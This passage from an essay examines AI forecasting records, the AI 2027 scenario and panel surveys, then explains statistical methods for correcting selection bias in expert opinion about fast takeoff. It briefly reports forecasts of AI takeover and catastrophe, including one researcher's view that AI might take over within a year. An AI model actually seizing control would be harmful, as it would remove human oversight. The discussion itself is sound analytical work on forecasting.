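| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% on one set of problems |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
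| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders overestimated it. He thinks people could have forecast quite well by assuming that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. If he is right, the groups with the most reason to exaggerate were more accurate than the groups chosen for their neutrality or their record of forecasting politics.

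Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had something to gain from this conclusion. But he also lists his own errors, and in the serious ones he predicted too little progress. He had expected AI to reach only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have done the same. That would have been reasonable given the uncertainty, but this one mistake would have made many of their forecasts too low.

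Forecasters who expected little change did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and so far it hasn't.

Benchmark results may also make forecasts of fast progress look more accurate than they were. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test designers need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they select neat ones and leave out messier real work. He cites internal OpenAI figures on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from benchmarks implied. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has not published equally detailed data. AI's performance on work inside laboratories matters more for an intelligence explosion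 than its test scores do, so this is a serious objection to reading the table as vindicating people who expect one.

### *AI 2027* and its authors

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a later assessment, the figure was nearer 75%. Todd, writing in October 2026, cites a range of 70% to 90% from the group and considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts.

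At 65% of the scenario's pace, two years of events would take about three years and one month, so a development due in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in May 2028. At 75%, the same events would take two years and eight months, and the development would arrive in December 2027. These dates assume the shortfall stays constant. In the scenario, progress accelerates once AI does much of the research, so a moderate early delay could shrink if that acceleration happens, or become very long if it doesn't.

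The authors graded their own scenario and had to decide which parts of a long story to count. Outsiders can at least check individual figures such as revenue, which the scenario underestimated.

In November 2025, Marcus noted in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI in 2027, and argued that the AI 2027 scenario had never deserved the attention it got. In January 2026, Qubit reported in *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* that Kokotajlo now expected AI that can improve itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier.

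These changes are some evidence against the idea that the group's members believe in rapid progress whatever happens, because people with fixed beliefs would not have announced later dates in 2025. They also show how uncertain the dates are, since an outsider who adopted the group's forecast at any one time would have had to revise it by years within months.

### When the panel expects general AI

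LEAP's eighth survey, run in April and May 2026, covered the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group put the chance of that at 80%. An expert who held the median view on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

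The definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over AI research long before it met this standard in every other profession. A panelist could therefore expect an intelligence explosion to begin in the 2030s and still answer 2050, perhaps because they thought high costs or a few hard-to-automate occupations would keep AI from meeting the full definition until then.

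The panel also judges the outcome it forecasts, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. If panelists differ from other experts, that selection will affect the verdict as well as the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run into trouble with this method in its first survey. The headline result was a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but panelists had forecast how the panel would describe the world in 2030. Someone who expected a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid might answer 25% while being sure that most would not. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem.

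LEAP also follows the same people over time. In 2025 and again in 2026, its members rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New members can't explain the increase, because the comparison excludes them. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', and on some questions they now expect slightly faster progress. For example, their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. Any tendency to expect slow change that superforecasters brought from forecasting politics seems to have weakened.

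The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. As in the survey of economists, "rapid" describes what AI can do by 2030, not how long takeoff lasts. The survey did not produce a new date for AGI.

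More recent forecasts come from individuals. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, described how the AI Futures Project, Christiano and others had shortened their timelines after a METR report from inside Anthropic. Christiano, whose 2018 post did much to make slow takeoff respectable, now predicted very rapid progress and thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. Zvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and disagreed with the AI Futures Project's higher estimate.

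This news is also subject to selection, because people who read the METR report and saw no reason to change their minds had nothing to announce, whereas Christiano gave three days of talks. Comparing these individual updates with LEAP's medians therefore doesn't show that the whole field moved from 2050 to 2027 in five months.

### Speed beyond human level

Two forecasters could expect human-level AI in the same year and agree about every benchmark until then, but disagree about whether AI will then take six months or 20 years to go far beyond human ability. Their scores would be identical until takeoff began. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust a forecaster about the pace of progress so far, but it can't show which of these two is right about takeoff.

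Predicting what would happen if AI reached certain abilities is closer to forecasting takeoff speed than predicting scores on a coding benchmark. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. But researchers can score such forecasts only if the conditions come about, and 18 people are a small sample.

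Self-selection among human writers could affect AI forecasts, even though AI forecasters answer whatever people ask them. These systems learned from human writing, so if believers in fast takeoff wrote most of what exists on the subject, their opinions would influence the AI. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, but such systems have had difficulty with conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on questions with an "if" than on ordinary ones. A forecast of takeoff speed is conditional because it concerns what happens if human-level AI arrives.

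The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that nobody has a tested method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. They think forecasts are useful in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, but they argue that policymakers should ask for the reasons behind such an estimate and not treat the number itself as authoritative. Their argument is about extinction, but forecasts of takeoff speed also lack a tested method.

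### Attention to forecasters who were right

Suppose 200 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. Each person has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. If journalists then interview only the top scorer, readers will see an excellent record that is due entirely to luck.

Forecasters have relevant knowledge, and a detailed prediction is much harder to get right by luck than a coin toss. Qubit suggests that *AI 2027* gained credibility partly because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had mostly come true. His record deserves some weight, but how much depends on how many other people published comparable scenarios at the time and were wrong, and few readers have heard of those people. The same applies to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whom Todd names as one of the few people to foresee AI's recent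 success in mathematics. Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters can also get attention before anyone knows whether they are right. Marcus says that Vice President Vance mentioned *AI 2027*, that *The New York Times* praised it, and that the podcasts he thinks influence the White House would not let him reply. He is an interested party, but a story that gives dates for the end of the world does make better material than a prediction that the next two years will be much like the last two.

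Panels such as LEAP reduce this problem because they record everyone's forecasts in advance, including those of people nobody would have remembered. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out which panelists were most accurate on questions like the coding benchmark, and then see what they believe about other topics. This could mistake a habit of guessing high for skill. Suppose that 300 panelists generally guess low, 100 generally guess high, and the two groups are equally skilled. If AI then makes one unexpected leap, nearly all the top scores will belong to the 100, and their views on takeoff will look like the views of the best forecasters. To avoid this, the institute would also need to rank people on questions where high guesses have failed, such as those about employment and economic growth.

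## Statistical corrections for selection, with worked numbers

In the example of the 1,000 researchers, the 29 who entered the field gave fast takeoff an average probability of 58%, while the whole group averaged 17%. Bounds, reweighting and a two-step model by the economist James Heckman are all attempts to recover the 17% when only the 29 can be seen. Bayesian discounting is used to estimate how much the field's opinion should change an outsider's view of takeoff, without first estimating the whole group's average.

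### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski's method needs no assumptions about people who don't respond. Suppose 20% of a population answers a yes-or-no question, and half of them say yes. Then at least 10% of the population would say yes. If everyone in the other 80% would also say yes, the total is 90%. The true share therefore lies between 10% and 90%, and the survey can't narrow that range.

The lower bound is the response rate multiplied by the share of respondents who say yes. The upper bound adds the share of people who didn't respond. The same calculation works for average probabilities, because every probability lies between 0% and 100%. For the field of 29, the average for the 1,000 researchers is between 1.7% and 98.8%. These bounds are correct but too wide to be much use.

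Nonresponse leaves wide bounds in real surveys too. In 2016, 29% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct. Because the response rate was 21%, the share among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 6% to 85%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how assumptions narrow the range, using an American election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 answered, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 54.4% chose Trump.

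| Assumption about the people who did not answer | Estimate for Trump | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 2.5 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

The first margin is the usual one and covers only random sampling error. The others also cover the largest error that nonresponse could cause under each assumption. Surveying more people at the same response rate would hardly reduce these margins. Even with an unlimited number of respondents, the second would still be 49.3 points.

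A survey about takeoff could use similar assumptions. If 20% of researchers respond and give an average of 20%, and the others' average is within ten points of that, the average for everyone lies between 12% and 28%. But this range can be far off if the real difference is larger. In the example, the 971 researchers outside the field have an average credence of about 16%, more than 40 points below the field's. Assuming a difference of at most ten points would put the population's average between 49% and 68%, when it is actually 17%.

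An experiment in Norway shows that this is a practical problem. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistical agency drew the sample at random from all adults and could link it to government records, which covered even the people who never answered. Some existing correction methods gave ranges that contained the true value but were wide. Others missed it, and even assumptions that seemed weak sometimes led to severely wrong conclusions. No government keeps records of people's opinions about takeoff, so the same mistake in a survey on takeoff would go unnoticed.

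### Reweighting

To get a single number, statisticians usually reweight the answers. They need each observed person's chance of being observed, s, and give that person a weight of 1/s. If p is the person's credence, the corrected average is:

sum of (p / s) ÷ sum of (1 / s)

In the field of 29, 20 members put the probability of fast takeoff at 80%. Each of them had a 20% chance of entering the field, so each represents five people, or 100 in total. The other nine members put the probability at 10%. Each of them had a 1% chance of entering, so each represents 100 people, or 900 in total. The corrected average is (100 × 80% + 900 × 10%) / 1,000, which is 17%.

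If someone wrongly estimates the doubters' entry rate at 2%, each doubter gets a weight of only 50 and the answer becomes 23%. If they estimate it at 0.5%, the answer becomes 14%. An error that doubles both groups' entry rates doesn't change the answer, because it halves every weight.

The entry rates are hard to find out. The doubters' rate is 1% because nine of 900 entered, but anyone who knows that there are 900 doubters can work out the population's average without weights. Pollsters avoid this problem by weighting on traits such as age and region, whose totals they can get from a census. This assumes that, among people with the same traits, opinions don't differ between those who answer and those who don't. Manski (2016) reports in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* that government agencies commonly make this assumption too.

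In the Norwegian survey, the assumption failed. People who took part had quite different jobs and earnings histories from those who didn't, and correcting for many known characteristics did little to reduce the differences. Dutz and colleagues found that some widely used weighting methods increased the bias. This is a reason to be cautious about the small effect reweighting had on the LEAP panel's results. The Forecasting Research Institute could correct for panelists' ties to effective altruism, but not for their interest in AI, which it hadn't measured.

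Weights also can't represent people who would never enter the field. Suppose the 900 doubters in the example consist of two groups of 450. The first group gives fast takeoff an 18% probability and enters at a rate of 2%, which produces the same nine entrants. The second gives it 2% and never enters. The average of all 1,000 people is still 17%, but the nine doubters who enter now say 18%. Weighting them to stand for all 900 gives an overall average of 24%, and no one could detect the error from the field's answers.

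Large weights also make the result less precise. Each doubter in the field stands for 100 people, so if one of the nine said 50% instead of 10%, the estimate would rise by four points. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted, independent people whose average would be as precise. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 29 members, that is 1,000² / (20 × 5² + 9 × 100²), or about 11. The election poll lost much less precision because its weights were more even. The pollsters reported an effective sample size of about 1,260 for its 1,532 respondents.

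### Heckman's two-step model

*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the difference between early and late respondents to estimate what people who never respond are like. Suppose 10% of researchers answer the first email and give fast takeoff an average probability of 24%, and another 10% answer a reminder and average 20%. If the trend continues and the remaining 80% average 16%, the whole group averages about 17%. But people who never answer may differ from late respondents in ways the trend doesn't capture. Dreyfus, for example, didn't overlook Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire but refused to fill it in.

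Heckman developed his model in the 1970s. Economists use it to study wages, for example, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. The first step estimates each person's chance of being observed, using information about both those who are and those who aren't. The second step uses that chance to correct the results for the people observed. In its simplest form, the model says:

average credence of those observed = μ + ρσλ

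Here μ is the population's average credence and σ is the spread of opinion. ρ is the correlation between credence and the unmeasured factors that lead people to take part. λ is the inverse Mills ratio, which grows as the participation rate falls. It is 0.80 when half the population takes part and 1.75 when a tenth does.

Suppose a survey team randomly offers researchers either $500 or $20 to take part. Half of those offered $500 accept, and they give fast takeoff an average probability of 25%. A tenth of those offered $20 accept, and their average is 34.5%. Because the offers were random, the opinions of the two full groups differ only by chance, so the 9.5-point gap comes from selection. Dividing the gap by the difference in λ, which is 0.95, gives ρσ = 10 points. The first group's λ is 0.80, so the population's average is 25 − 10 × 0.80, or 17%.

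If the team had offered everyone $500, its only result would have been the 25% average among respondents. That result fits a population average of 25% with no selection, 17% with ρσ at 10 points, or 9% with ρσ at 20 points. Randomizing the payment lets the team distinguish these cases because the payment affects whether people take part but not what they think about takeoff. Economists call such a variable an exclusion restriction.

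Heckman's model can produce an answer without an exclusion restriction by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve it assumes. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) explain in *Is the Magic Still There?* that the correction term may then nearly duplicate other variables in the analysis, which makes the results very imprecise. Two studies of criminal sentencing reported correlations of 0.9 or more between the correction term and the severity of the crime. Of the 25 criminology articles that Bushway and colleagues reviewed, only four used a variable that might have been a valid exclusion restriction.

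*Misaccounting for endogeneity* reports the same problem in management research, where only 54 of 165 relevant papers in leading journals claimed to have a valid exclusion restriction. In its simulations, Heckman's method without such a restriction was often less reliable than an ordinary regression that ignored selection. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) likewise recommends an ordinary regression on the observed cases when the correction term is too strongly correlated with the other variables.

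Randomly assigned payments would be a good exclusion restriction for surveys about takeoff. When Dutz and colleagues used them in Norway, people offered different amounts gave different answers, which showed that the survey was biased. But the people who took part only for a higher payment were even less like the non-participants than those who took part for less, so raising the response rate increased the bias.

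Heckman-style models were among the methods that did poorly there. Some non-participants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never seen it, and these two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. A model with a single kind of non-participant can't represent both. Dutz and colleagues got closer to the truth with a new model that treated the groups separately, using the payments to learn about people who declined and reminder emails to learn about people who hadn't seen the invitation.

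It is much harder to find something that affects entry into the field but not opinion. A student with an AI safety group at their university is more likely to join the field, but the group also teaches them its arguments. A fellowship that chose its members by lottery would also influence their opinions. Almost anything that brings people into the field will expose them to the views common in it, so researchers would have to record people's opinions as they enter.

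A fellowship could advertise a larger stipend at some randomly chosen universities and ask all applicants for their credence in fast takeoff. The larger stipend would change who applies but shouldn't change anyone's existing views. However, applicants might shade their answers towards what they expect the organisers to like, and few students would apply in either case. If 3% apply at universities with the larger stipend and 1% elsewhere, a one-point error in the gap between the two groups' average credences would shift the estimate for all students by nearly six points. With the participation rates of 50% and 10% in the survey example, the same error would shift the estimate by less than one point.

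### Bayesian discounting

An outsider who wants to know whether takeoff will be fast may not need the population's average at all. Bayes' rule, which gave the weight of one laboratory insider's statement earlier, also works for a whole field. It starts from a prior (the probability someone gives the claim before hearing what the field thinks) and compares how likely people who have studied the question deeply would be to agree if the claim were true and if it were false. In terms of odds:

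odds after hearing of the agreement = prior odds × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false)

A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the field would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. But if doubters tend to leave the field or never enter it, the field might well agree even if the claim is false. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the probability of agreement on a false claim rises.

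| Chance of agreement if the claim is false | Probability after hearing of the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

In the last row, the field would be just as likely to agree whether the claim was true or false, so its agreement is not evidence for the claim. Trammell's model of drop-out can produce a field like this.

The 0.6 in this calculation has to be estimated, and evidence about how people came to their beliefs can help. In Trammell's example in *ingroup deference*, half of a population initially gives a claim a probability of 1/3 and the other half gives it 1/2. One person then does research that has a 10% chance of raising her probability by 1/6, a 10% chance of lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of leaving it unchanged. Afterwards she reports a probability of 1/2.

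She could be a former skeptic who found something in her research or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. An outsider who can't tell which she is should therefore raise their own probability by a ninth of a sixth, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows she used to be a skeptic should raise it by the full sixth, and someone who knows she was always an enthusiast shouldn't change it. Trammell concludes that we should move towards a group if evidence explains more of its unusual belief than outsiders would expect, and away from it if evidence explains less.

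By this standard, a researcher who became convinced of fast takeoff after years of doubt gets more weight than one who was already convinced when they entered the field. Surveys that asked when people formed their opinions would provide much of the data needed for this calculation.

Trammell also applies his rule to explosive growth. He notes that Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on the subject at Open Philanthropy, had not been a strong believer a few years earlier. This suggests that Davidson's view came from evidence. But investors could profit from knowing that such growth was coming, so they have good reason to find out why people like Davidson believe in it. If most investors still disagree, it is harder to argue that they just haven't heard the case. Trammell suggests that they may not have found it worth looking into, because even a decent chance of explosive growth might not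 change how most people should invest.

### The same calculation for economists

Economists' skepticism should be treated the same way. Surveys have mostly asked economists about growth, so the claim here is that AI will cause explosive growth, again with a starting probability of 20%. If economists as a group would doubt the claim with probability 0.9 when it is false and 0.1 when it is true, their doubt lowers its probability to 3%.

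Suppose that training, journals and departures for AI organisations filter out most believers in explosive growth, so that economists would express doubt with probability 0.6 even if it were coming. Their doubts would lower the probability of explosive growth only to 14%. There is little direct evidence for a filter that strong, and economists do publish papers on the conditions for explosive growth. A figure of 0.3 may be more reasonable, and would lower the probability to 8%.

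The next table combines the judgments of AI specialists who agree with the claim and economists who doubt it, treating them as independent. A "discounted" group has a 0.6 chance of holding its view even if that view is wrong, instead of 0.1.

| | Economists at face value | Economists discounted |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists at face value | 20% | 60% |
| AI specialists discounted | 4% | 20% |

If the listener treats both groups the same, their opinions cancel out and the probability stays at 20%. Discounting only the economists raises it to 60%, and discounting only the AI specialists lowers it to 4%, a difference of 56 percentage points with the same evidence.

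### Counting independent witnesses

So far, each group has counted as a single witness. It is tempting to count every member separately, but many of them have read the same essays, attended the same events and talked to one another. If one influential essay contains a mistake, they may all repeat it. When each pair of people has errors with a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size of n people is:

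n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent people can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, adding 950 people to a group of 50 raises that number by only about 0.1.

Suppose each expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If three independent experts believe it, the odds rise eightfold, and a prior of 20% becomes 67%. Fifty independent experts would raise it almost to certainty. But if the errors of the 50 have a correlation of 0.3, they provide roughly as much evidence as three independent experts, and the probability rises only to about 67%.

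In the formula, ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors. It can't be estimated from how much they agree, since a group may agree because its members copy one another or because they are all correct. The best evidence comes from questions that already have answers. For example, most forecasters underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, so their errors on those questions were not independent. Shared reading alone doesn't prove that ρ is high, since the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed widely about the same text.

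Philosophers disagree about how to count people who share sources. Alvin Goldman, in a paper on which experts a novice should trust, argued against simply counting the experts on each side. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but replies that Goldman relied on a principle about non-independent experts that isn't true in general. It matters whether people check the arguments they adopt. If a reader would spot and reject half of all unsound arguments, their agreement doubles the odds that an argument is sound, even though they got it from someone else.

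The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes judging agreement by whether we should have expected it in advance. If we could have predicted with certainty that 20 people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts for only as much as one person's. This fits takeoff well, because when a lab or discussion group recruits people with similar views, their opinions can be predictable even if they never influence one another.

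A large effective sample size doesn't remove selection bias. Even if the 29 members of the field had formed their opinions independently, their average would still be 58%.

### Objections to discounting

In the calculation, the weight of expert agreement depends on how likely the experts would be to agree even if they were wrong. Almost any field attracts people who already believe in it, so discounting experts for that alone would be an excuse to ignore all of them. Most people who study evolution accepted it before they specialised, but the chance that they would still agree if it were false is tiny, because fossils and genetic tests would have given them many opportunities to find out. Takeoff offers far fewer such tests, since nobody has observed one.

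If the field would agree just as often whether or not the claim is true, its agreement is not evidence either way. The listener should then discount it entirely and return to the prior of 20%, but not go below it.

A group's past successes might justify trusting it more. One commenter on *ingroup deference* argued that effective altruists had been unusually open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that more of these had been coming true. Trammell replied that other people can see this record too, so anyone who gives it more weight than others do needs some reason to think they understand it better than others.

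The table with the economists shows how much room there is for bias in deciding whom to discount. Someone who likes the idea of explosive growth can easily think of reasons why economists are closed-minded, and someone who dislikes it can do the same with AI specialists. One safeguard is to write down how strongly each group filters opinion, and the evidence for this, before learning what the group believes. It is too late to do that for well-known groups, but people can still check whether they would accept the same evidence of filtering against the side they favour.

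People on both sides also dismiss opponents for not having read enough. Trammell gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than Yudkowsky does. Some people dismiss Zuckerberg's view because he has spent less time on the arguments. But Zuckerberg disagrees despite knowing that Yudkowsky has studied the subject for decades, and Trammell counts that as evidence too. Their disagreement is about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to takeoff speed.

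The hardest objection to answer is that the listener's 20% prior may itself be shaped by selection. If it came from essays by people in the field, updating on the field's opinion would count that opinion twice. Someone who first met the idea of takeoff on LessWrong will have heard different arguments from someone who met it in an economics department, and neither can find a starting point free of selection. They can at least try several priors. With the ratio of 1.5 that strong filtering gives, a prior of 5% rises to 7% and one of 50% rises to 60%, so people who disagreed before will still disagree afterwards.

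Even a well-corrected probability can mislead a decision if it is averaged separately from the payoffs. Another argument in the comments on *ingroup deference* involved a person who thinks a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives 50% of $550, or $275. Averaging the two expected values, $900 and $10, gives $455. The same problem could arise in AI safety, since people who expect a fast takeoff may also think early work is worth more. Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can handle this if the calculation matches each payoff to its possibility.

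### Judging the arguments directly

Bounds, reweighting and Heckman's model can at best recover what a population thinks, and the population may be wrong. Bayesian discounting addresses whether a claim is true, but people mostly have to guess the probabilities it uses. Reading the arguments avoids some of these problems, because a sound argument is sound no matter who believes it or why. When Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI research could already accelerate by itself, a reader can check the calculation without knowing how they came to study the subject. The reader still has to trust other people for the inputs, such as Anthropic's survey of its own engineers.

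Readers can also be bad judges of arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes refusing to change his mind about ancient history even when an unorthodox argument seems to make complete sense, because he can't evaluate arguments in that field. If a false argument would convince him as often as a true one, the fact that he is convinced isn't evidence that the argument is true. Someone with no background in AI or economics could be in the same position with takeoff.

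Bayes' rule can compare judging the arguments oneself with relying on a field's consensus. Suppose a reader would find the case for fast takeoff convincing 60% of the time if takeoff will be fast and 40% of the time if it won't. Being convinced then multiplies the odds of fast takeoff by 1.5. A field's consensus also multiplies them by 1.5 when filtering raises the chance of false agreement to 0.6, so a reader who is only slightly better than a coin toss can learn as much from the arguments as from a heavily filtered consensus. If the chance of false agreement is 0.1, the consensus multiplies the odds by nine, and few readers could do better alone.

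The two sources overlap. If the experts believe in fast takeoff because of one argument, and the reader also finds it convincing, multiplying by both ratios counts that argument twice. The experts' agreement then mainly helps the reader check whether they have missed a mistake.

Selection also affects which arguments a reader sees, but a reader who knows how someone chose them can use that knowledge. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* explains how a weak argument for a claim can be evidence against it. Suppose an argument for fast takeoff has a 30% chance of being strong if takeoff will be fast and a 5% chance if it won't. One weak argument picked at random lowers a prior of 20% to about 16%. But if an advocate has looked through ten independent arguments and offers a weak one as the best, all ten must be weak, and the probability falls from 20% to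 about 1%.

Ten arguments about takeoff would rarely be independent, so the real drop should be smaller. Readers can still test a one-sided literature without a survey or a list of the people who left, by asking its authors for their single best argument and judging it closely.
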